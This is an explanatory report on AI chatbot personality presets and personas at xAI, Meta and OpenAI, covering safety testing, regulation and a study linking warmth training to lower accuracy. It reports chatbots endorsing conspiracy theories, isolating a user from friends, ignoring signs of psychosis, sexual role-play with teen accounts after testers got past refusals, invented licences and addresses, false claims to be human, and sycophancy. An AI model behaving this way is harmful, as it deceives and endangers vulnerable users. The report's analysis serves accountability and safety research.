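In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, cited in the preprint by FitzGerald and colleagues, long chats with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in particular conspiracy theories by around 20 percent, and the effect lasted more than two months. GPT-4 Turbo was arguing against the theories and had facts to support it, so the result doesn't establish that a ranting character could strengthen such beliefs. It does make it harder to assume that conversations with one have no effect.

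The exposed prompt is evidence of what xAI wanted the character to be like, but much weaker evidence of harm. The OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, is inconsistent about whether harm occurred. Its AI-generated assessment of the whole case refers to "realized harm", while its AI-generated assessment of 404 Media's article says the article reports no actual harm. It is also unclear whether xAI had released this version of the character. Social Media Today described it as still in development, although Grok had offered a Conspiracy voice since February.

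### Testing Grok with teenagers' accounts

Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026, using accounts for ages 13 to 17. Its testers used the iOS app, the website and Grok's account on X, on free and paid plans. They tested text, voice, images and companions, with Kids Mode on and off. They did not use sophisticated tricks to get around the safeguards. They rated the overall risk to teenagers "unacceptable".

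In these tests, Grok treated it as plausible that 9/11 was an inside job and that the moon landing was faked. It also agreed that a user's friends were "government plants", and told the user that real bonds exist only "between two awake minds like us". That reply gives the user a reason to trust Grok over everyone else, and a persona could produce it without any instruction to persuade.

When another tester described hearing voices, Grok responded with a theory about government surveillance through "smart drywall" and did not suggest seeking help. If Grok was playing a conspiracist character, it stayed in that role even though the tester gave no sign of treating the conversation as a game.

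The assessment often doesn't identify which mode produced an answer. The preset is a likely cause of the drywall theory if Conspiracy Mode produced it, but removing the preset wouldn't fix the problem if default Grok did. The mental health findings have the same gap. In one case, Grok mentioned ADHD, mania and anxiety to an account for a 14-year-old who had reported ordinary tiredness and poor concentration, but the assessment doesn't attribute this to the therapist mode.

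The assessment also doesn't report how often Grok gives these answers to a teenager's account, only that it can. The Fun Mode study compares a preset with the default on the same questions, but it used a model from 2024. A similar comparison for the current Conspiracy or therapist modes would be far more informative than either study, and apparently nobody has published one.

The finding about Good Rudi is easier to interpret because it is tied to a named preset. Good Rudi was the only companion available to teenagers who gave the app their real age. In long conversations, it began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and produce explicit sexual content. Whatever the cause, xAI had not kept the companion for teenagers separate from the adult ones, and a short test would probably have missed the problem.

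### Adult choice and weak age checks

xAI's argument for the modes is that users should decide. Its FAQ tells them, "You control how Grok responds to you", and gives choosing a persona as an example. Someone who selects Unhinged has asked to be insulted, and labels such as Conspiracy and Sexy (18+) are franker about what they contain than many of ChatGPT's. People enjoy crude comedians and stories about Bigfoot, and it isn't obvious that an AI company should refuse to supply them.

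Musk has also argued that competitors' assistants are too restrictive and politically slanted. Techzine pointed out that people could previously get an uncensored voice chatbot only through unofficial means, such as tricking a product into ignoring its rules. An official mode at least has a company responsible for it, and keeping it separate could in principle keep extreme content away from people who don't want it.

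Critics doubt that the modes are worth the risk or that separating them works. TechRadar warned that Unlicensed Therapist could easily give misleading or unhelpful advice, and asked how much of the voice feature was useful and how much was spectacle. In Common Sense Media (2026), the organization's head of AI assessments, Robbie Torney, called Grok "among the worst we've seen". He blamed the combination of a Kids Mode that doesn't work and explicit material everywhere.

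xAI has replied to parts of this. Its terms of service set a minimum age of 13, require a parent's permission below 18, and warn of coarse language, crude humour and sexual situations. In January 2026 it restricted sexualised edits of real people's photos after an international backlash, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported. That is an image feature, though, and the restriction doesn't address complaints about companions or mock therapy. xAI has also made written safety commitments, which are a separate matter from how the modes behave.

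For adults, I find xAI's argument fairly strong when applied to Unhinged and Sexy, where the label describes the experience and the user can leave. It is weaker for the therapist and the conspiracist. Users can't meaningfully consent to a false claim they don't recognise as false, the way they can to being sworn at, and someone in distress may find it hard to remember that the therapist is a character.

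The argument from adult choice also depends on the user being an adult. Common Sense Media found that Grok's website didn't ask users their age and that the app accepted whatever birth date they entered. A teenager who entered a false one could use every mode and companion, and kept that access even after mentioning school or parents in the conversation.

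## Meta's AI characters and celebrity personas

xAI invented its companions, whereas Meta built many of its first characters around real people. On 27 September 2023 the company launched Meta AI, its general assistant, and with it 28 characters that people could message on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) lists 14 of them with the celebrities who played them. The model Kendall Jenner was Billie, a "ride-or-die companion". The American football player Tom Brady was Bru, who argued about sport, and the rapper Snoop Dogg was a Dungeon Master who told adventure stories.

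Each celebrity character had an invented name, a backstory and its own Instagram and Facebook profiles. Many also had a specialist role. Perry helped with golf strokes and Max with cooking, so users could judge their advice by the results. Bad advice is much harder to recognize when it comes from characters who offered company, such as Billie and Sally, a "free-spirited friend" played by the footballer Sam Kerr.

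The choice of character could also affect how recent the assistant's information was. At launch, most of the characters had little information about anything after 2022 because Meta hadn't yet connected them to search, while Meta AI, Bru and Perry had more recent information. Someone who asked Victor, the triathlete played by the basketball player Dwyane Wade, about a recent race might therefore have got a worse answer than Meta AI would have given.

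### Users become the authors

Meta withdrew the celebrity characters in the summer of 2024, less than a year after launching them. None had built an especially large following, according to a report in The Information quoted in Siegler's *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots* (2024). Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024) notes that Meta reportedly paid top creators up to $5 million. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company had learned a lot from building the characters, and described its new tool, AI Studio, as "an evolution".

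Meta launched AI Studio in the US on 29 July 2024 (Meta, 2024). Users chose a character's name, personality, tone, picture and tagline, starting from a template or from scratch, and could keep the character private or publish it. Early examples included a "stress ball" character for bad days at work and an adviser on camera lenses. Instagram creators could also build an AI version of themselves to answer fans' messages, with a label on its replies.

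Like the GPTs that ChatGPT users build, these characters aren't strictly presets. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reviewed characters that Meta hadn't written but had approved and recommended as "popular", and found that the vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults.

On 10 August 2026 Meta stopped letting people create or edit AI Studio characters so that it could concentrate on products built on its newer model, Muse Spark. Existing characters remain active, and Meta is moving them to its latest models. A character written for Llama 3.1, the model behind AI Studio at launch, may therefore run on a model its author never tried. If the character starts to behave differently, the author can't adjust its wording.

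### Five famous voices

In September 2024, Meta added spoken conversations to Meta AI. CNN (2024) reported that users could choose between computer-generated voices and those of celebrities, who had worked with Meta on the feature. Meta (2024) named the five celebrities as Awkwafina, Judi Dench, John Cena, Keegan-Michael Key and Kristen Bell, and said they would "add a little fun". Meta did not give the celebrity voices new names or life stories.

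| Option | Period | What it adds to Meta AI | Who wrote the personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity-played characters | September 2023 to summer 2024 | A famous face, an invented name, a backstory and often a specialist role | Meta |
| AI Studio characters | From July 2024, with no new ones since August 2026 | Any name, picture, role and manner the maker chooses | Users, sometimes from Meta's templates |
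| Licensed celebrity voices | Announced in September 2024 | A famous voice | Nobody, on Meta's description |

By that description, the voices change only how Meta AI sounds, so they aren't personality presets. In the Journal's tests, though, Meta AI sometimes answered as the celebrity. In Cena's voice, it talked about losing "my wrestling career" and its sponsors. When asked, it also spoke as characters the actors had played, including Princess Anna from Disney's *Frozen* in Bell's voice. The testers' questions probably prompted much of this, since a chatbot will often accept a role that a user gives it, but a famous voice encourages such questions.

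### Whether users know who is talking

ChatGPT's Cynical preset makes it sarcastic without appearing to introduce another person, but users can mistake a character with a face and a name for a real person. The Independent's *Meta unveils ‘creepy’ AI chatbot that looks exactly like Kendall Jenner* reported that when Meta released a video of Billie, some Instagram users couldn't tell whether they were watching Jenner herself. Gizmodo noted that Billie's profile had a grey label reading "AI managed by Meta". A post on the same profile compared chatting with Billie to having an older sister.

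Meta compared the celebrities to actors playing roles in a film. Fortune (2023) reported that younger users might not grasp the distinction between actor and role. The comparison is also weak for adults, because film audiences can't message a character at any hour and get a reply.

PC Gamer, summarising a Reuters investigation, described a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall while rushing to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he believed was a woman in New York. The chatbot had flirted with him and encouraged him to visit a made-up address. Its name and sisterly role appear to come from Jenner's character.

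A backstory also prompts questions that a writing style doesn't, such as where the character lives or trained, and a language model can nearly always produce a plausible answer. 404 Media found that therapy chatbots in AI Studio invented licence numbers and credentials. In the Journal's tests, one character told an Oakland-based reporter that it was also from Oakland, then suggested meeting at a real café within six blocks of him.

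When a character invents a professional licence or a street address, or claims to be human, it can do more damage than an ordinary factual error because people use such details to decide whom to trust and where to go. A label on the profile is a weak remedy when the character contradicts it in conversation. Characters would be safer if they could have favourite bands and childhood memories but never made these claims.

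### Whose permission Meta needed

The celebrities who took part in 2023 had agreed to play their characters, and Meta promised creators control over the AI versions of themselves. According to people familiar with the voice deals, some worth up to seven figures, Meta also assured the five actors that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. In the Journal's tests, the voices were still used in such conversations.

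Bell's voice option involved at least two sets of rights, because Bell could license her voice but Disney owns Princess Anna. A Disney spokesman said the company had never authorised Meta to feature its characters in inappropriate scenarios and had demanded that it stop.

In late August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's apps hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of stars such as Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson without their permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two Swift "parodies". Over several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real people. Meta attributed the problem partly to failures in enforcing its own rules, and removed about a dozen of the bots shortly before Reuters published its report.

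Meta's use of people's likenesses without asking them first became an issue again in July 2026. A new Meta AI feature, which created images rather than characters, let users generate them from any adult's public Instagram account unless the owner had opted out. The talent agency CAA called for "clear, documented consent", and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out. Meta withdrew the feature within days, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta scraps AI Muse Image feature that scraped Instagram accounts*.

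### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The Journal began testing in January 2025, after learning that Meta employees had raised concerns about sexual role-play. Over several months, its reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and user-made characters. They posed as users of different ages and set up some accounts as belonging to 13-year-olds.

Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with those accounts, even when the tester first stated an age and school grade. It did the same in Cena's voice with a user who identified as a 14-year-old girl. Some user-made characters presented themselves as children and still engaged in romantic or sexual role-play with adults. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

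The chatbots' sexual conversations seem more likely to have resulted from a decision about the whole product than from the celebrity voices. The Journal found that the chatbots talked about sex just as readily in other voices, and Meta AI did so in its default voice. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the team was being too cautious. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

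Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and described the scenario as "not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Its objection about frequency is fair, because the testers were looking for failures and the Journal doesn't report what share of ordinary conversations go this way. Meta also blamed people who "spend hours manipulating our products", but one of its own employees had written internally that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even for a user who claimed to be 13. The Journal's sources also said the main use of Meta's personas was companionship, often with romantic overtones, so romantic conversation itself was not unusual.

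After the Journal shared its findings, Meta gave accounts registered to teenagers a separate version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing, and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Adults could still engage in romantic role-play. In tests shortly before publication, Meta AI still often allowed such role-play with users who said they were underage, which suggests that the new limits depended more on the account's registered age than on what the user wrote.

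### The guidelines Reuters obtained

Reuters reported that an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", set out for staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to accept when building and training the company's AI products. The report was by Horwitz, who had also written the Journal's investigation. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

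Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reported that Meta's rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. The rules also allowed chatbots to generate false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. PC Gamer reported that chatbots could invent information if they included a disclaimer. As with Grok's doctor and therapist personas, users may give more weight to the role than to the disclaimer.

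The document states that its standards don't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, and permitting a reply is different from instructing a model to produce it. Still, the document suggests that Meta had foreseen romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. In a letter to the company, Senator Edward J. Markey's office argued that Meta had changed the rules only because of the reporting.

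In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces it. The distinction matters for AI Studio because a user may have written a character's short description, but Meta's model writes every reply, so Meta can't treat the conversation as a user's post.

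### Teenagers lose the characters

Meta began restricting teenagers' access before either investigation appeared. The Journal reported that in late 2024, after lobbying from staff, Zuckerberg approved barring registered teen accounts from user-made chatbots. Days after the Journal's story in April 2025, 404 Media tried to open AI Studio from several accounts registered to minors and got only an error page.

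Teenagers evidently kept access to some characters. In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) a way for parents to turn off their children's one-on-one chats with the characters. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI itself (Ortutay, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, 2025).

In January 2026 Meta went further and announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its characters worldwide. According to Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*, the pause covers anyone who gave a teenager's birthday or whom Meta's age-prediction technology classifies as a teenager. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that the announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children. Oreskovic (2026) reported that adults kept access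 to the characters.

The pause stops teenagers from using personas but not the general assistant, Meta AI. This distinction doesn't fit the evidence especially well, because Meta AI itself produced some of the worst conversations in the Journal's tests. Much of the protection for teenagers therefore depends on whether the separate version of Meta AI works.

Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, reported that Meta planned to bring characters back in a version limited to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta did not mention this version in its August update to AI Studio. In October 2026, Meta extended parental supervision to the Meta AI app. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reported that parents can see the topics a teenager has raised over the past seven days, but not the conversations. Parents may therefore be unable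 to tell whether a teenager asked a question about dating or role-played a date.

### Regulators turn to persona chatbots

In May 2025 the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) wrote to Meta about personas that impersonated Bell, Dench and Cena, citing the Journal's report. The Illinois Attorney General says he later co-led a coalition that called on AI companies to keep chatbots out of sexual conversations with children.

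Character.AI, an app for chatting with characters based on real or fictional people, was also a target. Families in several states sued the company. The first lawsuit concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after sexualised conversations with a *Game of Thrones* character, Fortune (2026) reported when Character.AI and Google settled. Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

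In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission asked how the companies develop and approve characters, make money from engagement, and test for harm to children. It issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders by themselves do not limit what a persona may do.

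ArcaMax reported that California passed new laws on chatbot safety in 2025. One of them, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires similar reminders for users of any age. Both states require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

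California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition doesn't require a name or a face, so a warm enough general assistant could also fall under the law. Neither state's companion law sets rules on whose likeness a character may use, so neither settles the question of consent.

Meta's largest settlement with the states barely addresses its AI characters. In August 2026, Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay about $18 billion over ten years and to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists time limits, a night-time block and stronger age checks, all subject to court approval, but doesn't mention AI characters. Whitford and Miller's *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (2026) reports that Colorado's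 attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the same day that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern".

The settlement also exempts direct messages from the time limits and the night-time block so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. Instagram users reach Meta's characters through the same messaging system. If Meta brings its characters back for teenagers, someone will have to decide whether the exemption covers chats with the characters.

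## What developers say a preset leaves unchanged

OpenAI writes on its help page that switching personality has no effect on "what ChatGPT can or cannot do, or the safety rules it follows". The company also wants requested emails and code to follow the request more than the preset's style. OpenAI does not promise on that page that answers will be equally accurate or honest, though a user could easily assume they will be.

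A claim that a preset leaves an assistant unchanged can refer to at least five things. The first is its capabilities, meaning its skills and tools, such as web search. The second is its safety rules, which are its instructions about what to refuse and how to treat someone at risk. The third is its factual accuracy, or how often its statements are true. The fourth is its honesty, here meaning how ready it is to tell users things they need to know but may not like. The fifth is the quality of the artefacts users request, such as emails and programs.

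An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a Cynical answer could follow every safety rule but get the dose of a medicine wrong. Everything in an Efficient answer could be true, but it could leave out a side effect that would have changed the reader's mind.

The closest Grok equivalent to OpenAI's statement would be a clause in SpaceXSI's (2026) Acceptable Use Policy, in force since 14 August, but SpaceXSI does not mention modes, personas or companions in it.

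| Claim | OpenAI, on ChatGPT's styles | SpaceXSI, on Grok's modes | Meta, on its characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capabilities | Asserted on the help page | Not in the usage policy | Not established |
| Same safety rules | Asserted on the help page | Same rules for all users, but no statement about Grok's own rules | Not established |
| Same factual accuracy | Not asserted | Not in the usage policy | Not established |
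| Same honesty towards the user | Not on the help page, but implied by the Model Spec | Not in the usage policy | Not established |
| Same quality of requested artefacts | Partly: they should follow the request, and code should be "clear" and "functional" | Not in the usage policy | Not established |

SpaceXSI's policy covers everyone who uses Grok, so users may not use it to stalk a person or develop a weapon, whether they have selected Unhinged or left the default on. But these are rules for users. SpaceXSI tells them to respect "our guardrails" without listing them or stating whether they are the same in every mode. It also forbids users to misrepresent their credentials, but does not specify what credentials Grok may claim when it plays a doctor.

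xAI's model cards and risk framework are a more natural place for a promise about how the model behaves. The gap in the usage policy therefore doesn't show that the company has never made one.

Meta's policies may also have made a promise about its characters, but its conduct suggests that a character can change more than the style of a reply. Most of its celebrity characters launched without Meta AI's search connection, so a user who switched to one lost search. Meta also paused teenagers' access to the characters but not to Meta AI, which would be an odd precaution if the two differed only in tone.

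### What the Model Spec implies about honesty

OpenAI explains its position more fully in the Model Spec than on the help page. The October 2025 edition uses the term "guidelines" for defaults that an implicit instruction can change (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't need to ask for swearing separately.

Honesty is one level higher, so the assistant can set it aside only when explicitly asked, for example to make up government statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI's definition of lying includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. An Efficient answer would meet that definition if the assistant knowingly left out a crucial warning, but not merely because the answer was brief.

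The ranking by itself does not protect honesty from a preset, because OpenAI writes the presets and its own instructions outrank the honesty default. In one of the Spec's examples, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the answer OpenAI marks as correct is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." A model that obeyed the ranking would presumably follow a similar instruction in a preset.

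OpenAI closes this gap for ChatGPT with a separate commitment that, in its own consumer products, customization and personalization "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level", except where the law requires it. The style menu is on the Personalization settings page, so the commitment clearly covers presets. Honesty and objectivity both rank above guidelines, so OpenAI has in effect promised that no ChatGPT style will override them.

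That is a promise about what OpenAI will write, and users have to trust the company to keep it. In its March 2026 post on the Spec, OpenAI stated part of the promise more narrowly, saying it would never use system messages "to intentionally compromise objectivity". A preset that accidentally made answers less objective would not violate that wording.

OpenAI also commits in the Spec to being more open when it adapts the model's behaviour "in significant ways", including through system messages. It has published much of the prompt for one retired ChatGPT style, Nerdy. OpenAI may reasonably think that it owes users only descriptions of the current styles if these affect only tone, but the case for publishing the prompts is considerably stronger if the styles affect advice.

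OpenAI has updated the Spec twice since October 2025. According to the summaries in its release notes, the December update added the rules for teenagers, and the August 2026 update revised them, clarified how the model should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about its capabilities and limits. The summaries list no change to the commitment on customization, though both updates also included smaller edits.

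### The argument for "unchanged"

OpenAI doesn't set out its reasoning step by step, but the help page and the Spec together suggest an argument like this:

1. A preset only instructs the model how to communicate.
2. The model's abilities and rules come from elsewhere, namely its training, its tools and OpenAI's general instructions.
3. If a preset conflicts with the rules, the rules take priority.

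Conclusion: switching presets leaves the abilities and the rules as they were.

This is a good argument for a preset like Professional, but its conclusion covers only two of the five claims, capabilities and safety rules, plus honesty to the extent that honesty is a rule. It doesn't cover accuracy, which is how often the model's answers are right. A line in the prompt can't change a model's abilities, because those are in its weights and tools, but any instruction in the prompt can affect its accuracy, including one about tone. Such instructions can also affect the quality of an email or a program the model writes.

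Even when two presets have the same safety rules, the model can break those rules more often under one preset than the other. OpenAI's sentence on the help page would still be true in that case, because the rules haven't changed, but a user who took it to mean that the presets are equally safe would be wrong.

### Whether a preset only affects communication

This premise is false if the preset's text also instructs the model on what to include, recommend or believe. OpenAI says Friendly and Candid provide content such as trade-offs and warnings, so the premise is doubtful for those presets.

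OpenAI's sample answers also show differences in judgement, not only in tone. One user, whose message was read an hour ago without a reply, asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The Professional answer is "yes, you're probably overthinking it", and Friendly and Candid both open with "Probably". The Efficient answer is that an hour's silence isn't unusual, but that without more data "you cannot conclude anything". Most of the styles give a verdict that might let the user stop worrying, but Efficient gives none. With only one sample per style, this difference may be chance.

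The premise that a preset changes an assistant's style but not its content fits writing-style presets best, and it fits Professional almost completely. It is false by design for content presets. For example, xAI gave Grok's conspiracist preset a set of beliefs as well as a voice, and a user who selects it wants both.

It is less clear what a persona leaves unchanged. A name and a cheerful manner may change only how the assistant talks, but a persona with a backstory has to answer personal questions in character, and those answers are factual claims that the default assistant would not have made.

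### Whether abilities and rules come from elsewhere

This premise is mostly plausible for ChatGPT's current styles because the model stays the same and nothing on OpenAI's help page suggests that any style has fewer tools.

Developers' claims about what a preset leaves unchanged could be false in three ways. A developer could give presets different tools, as Meta did with its first characters. It could have the preset itself permit certain content, as xAI seems to have done with Sexy (18+), which is meant to produce explicit content. Or it could train the model for the preset, as OpenAI did with Nerdy, which changes weights that every other style shares.

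The premise therefore fits a writing-style preset that consists only of a prompt. It also fits a persona that runs on the same model with the same tools as the default assistant. It fits content presets worst, because they mainly determine what the assistant may say.

Even the mildest styles raise another difficulty, because some safety rules govern how the assistant communicates. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on users' real-world relationships to the Spec and gave it the highest authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. The section bars ChatGPT from flirting unprompted or initiating "undue emotional familiarity".

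OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who writes that they feel a little lonely tonight. In the acceptable reply, ChatGPT says it is sorry to hear that, offers to talk and asks what would help. In the unacceptable one, it says it wishes it could be there to hold the user and adds, "You are so special to me." Neither reply contains advice or information. They differ in warmth and intimacy, which is close to what the Friendly preset and the warmth control adjust.

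OpenAI can't fully separate style from safety, and its rules reflect that. This is partly reassuring, because a limit should still apply when a user turns warmth up. xAI's Ani, whose appeal is largely flirtation, could hardly exist under the same rule. But a warm preset also brings the model closer to the limit in ordinary conversation, and the model has to determine where that limit is.

### Whether the rules take priority

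Whether a preset leaves other behavior unchanged depends on what the model does, which a written ranking can't guarantee. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target and usually writes it up to about three months ahead of its models' behavior. Its March post gives several reasons models fall short. Training can lag behind the text or teach something that contradicts it, and no training covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

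That last reason matters most for presets. Suppose a model has learned, mostly in the default style, to correct users who are wrong about their tax deadline. It may have learned a general habit of correcting people, or a habit tied to the phrasing used in training. If the habit is tied to phrasing, the model could correct users less often in a style with very different phrasing, even though nobody had changed a rule.

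Ranking instructions by priority also helps only when two of them conflict. A preset that told the model to help with a bomb would obviously conflict with a safety rule, and the safety rule should prevail. A preset that asks for warmth doesn't tell the model to agree with a false claim, but it could still push many small choices towards agreement, such as whether to open with the praise or the problem. The model would then have no conflict to resolve. Experiments are needed to test whether warmth has this effect.

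Of the three premises, this one depends least on the kind of preset and most on how well the developer has trained the model. Writing-style presets rarely conflict with a safety rule, so they seldom test it, while content presets test it constantly. Personas tend to test it over time. For example, Good Rudi, xAI's child-friendly counterpart to Bad Rudi, drifted into explicit material during long conversations.

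### The same style under different rules

Two people using the same preset may be under different safety rules, even if no preset changes those rules. The Spec has a level of authority partly so that OpenAI can vary the rules at that level by product or by the user's age.

OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (6 August 2026) that it had trained the model to avoid romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18. The model should also avoid presenting itself to those users as a substitute for real-world relationships. OpenAI backed the training with protections outside the model. The post doesn't mention personality styles, but the restrictions depend on the user's age, so they should apply in every style.

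OpenAI extended these rules twelve days later in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), writing that with teenagers ChatGPT should not use romantic language at all, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The teen rules build on the Under-18 Principles from *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

Adults can end up under these rules too. According to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a separate OpenAI help page, the company's estimate of a user's age can change, and an adult misjudged as a teen keeps the teen protections until they verify their age. If ChatGPT refuses to play a love scene with that adult, they could wrongly blame the Friendly preset.

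Teenagers can still choose a style. A screenshot in Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* shows the base style menu and the warmth and enthusiasm controls available in a teenager's test account linked to a parent's. They suggest that these settings may be in tension with the new rules, because a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally "regardless of what the model is instructed to claim about itself". They raised this concern before testing the product.

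The problem is clearest with the enthusiasm control. OpenAI says that turning it up adds excitement, but ChatGPT must not imply to a teenager that it has feelings. It can probably say "What a great idea" but not "I'm so excited for you." In less clear cases, the model has to determine how excited it can sound without claiming to be excited.

### Evaluations by preset

A developer could test most of the five claims directly by asking the same questions under every preset and comparing the answers. OpenAI publishes several sets of results that come close to such a comparison.

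*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, which covers honesty and factuality as well as personality and style. OpenAI charts the results by section of the Spec and by model. Since August 2026, it has also added evaluations for users under 18 to its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. It describes these evaluations by topic, such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence.

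OpenAI has also published accuracy figures from an internal test of its models on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures compare models, so they don't show whether Friendly makes more mistakes than Efficient on the same model.

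OpenAI mentions no breakdown by preset in its announcement of these results. A system card may include one, but the help page where OpenAI promises unchanged capabilities and safety rules gives sample answers and doesn't refer users to any measurements. OpenAI has probably come closest to reporting such a measurement with its claim, made without scores, that a warmer Default was no more sycophantic than before.

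For Grok, the comparisons come from outsiders. FitzGerald and colleagues studied Fun Mode. Common Sense Media (2026) also tested Grok, but its results are less useful here because it often doesn't identify the mode.

OpenAI could do better by running its Spec tests once under each of ChatGPT's seven styles. The tests use a small number of representative examples to cover as much of the Spec as possible, so this would probably cost the company very little.

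## Whether a change of tone changes the answer

OpenAI's help page shows how ChatGPT answers "Could I teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket?" in each of its seven styles. The Default answer begins "Technically… maybe", the Efficient one "Possible but limited", and the Candid one "Short answer: not really". These openings differ mostly because "use" means something different in each answer. According to the Efficient answer, a raccoon might hold the racket or tap a ball for food, but couldn't play tennis in any meaningful sense. The Candid answer rules out only what the user is "picturing", presumably a game of tennis.

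Two answers to the same question can differ in wording, emphasis, confidence or verdict, and the raccoon answers contain an example of each.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | Raccoons have "dexterous forepaws" (Efficient) or "nimble little hands" (Friendly) |
| Emphasis | Default starts with the jars and cages raccoons can open, while Efficient spends more words on what their arms can't do |
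| Confidence | Raccoons "could grip and move a racket" (Efficient), or you "might" get one to hold it (Quirky) |
| Verdict | "Maybe" (Default) or "not really" (Candid), at least in the opening words |

The answers also give different factual reasons, which a vet could check. According to the Cynical answer, raccoons probably lack the fine motor skills to swing a racket, whereas the Efficient one describes their paws as dexterous and gives their shoulders, arms and muscles as the problem.

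When the user asks about the unanswered message, Friendly and Candid open with "Probably", while Efficient gives no verdict. But Candid also tells the user to treat silence as "unknown, not negative", which brings it closer to Efficient. Friendly is the most reassuring, because it treats an hour's silence as too short to mean "they're ignoring you", which ChatGPT can't know. A user who believes it might wait for a reply that isn't coming, so a difference in confidence could matter more here than in the answers about raccoons.

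OpenAI selected these answers as illustrations. The Default and Candid answers about the raccoon break off before they list the obstacles, so it is unclear whether they would list the same ones. Measuring a preset's effect would take hundreds of questions with known answers, and nobody appears to have published such a test of ChatGPT's named presets. The closest evidence comes from researchers who trained or prompted models to take on custom personalities.

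### Training models to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how training a model to be friendlier affects its accuracy. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

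The 2025 preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the instructions for rewriting the replies. The researchers asked GPT-4o to preserve "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content" while validating the user's feelings, offering reassurance and writing as if to a trusted friend. As a check, they compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

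The researchers asked each model, before and after the training, 500 questions from each of three collections: general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine. They added 125 questions about disinformation, including conspiracy theories. The medical questions came from exams, so they reworded them to sound like a user asking about a brother or a daughter. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marking.

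The warm models made more mistakes in every collection. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points, which is a lot for models that started with error rates between 4% and 35%.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web summary of the same study, gives an example. When a user asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models explain that it's a hoax. A model trained to be warm might wrongly answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

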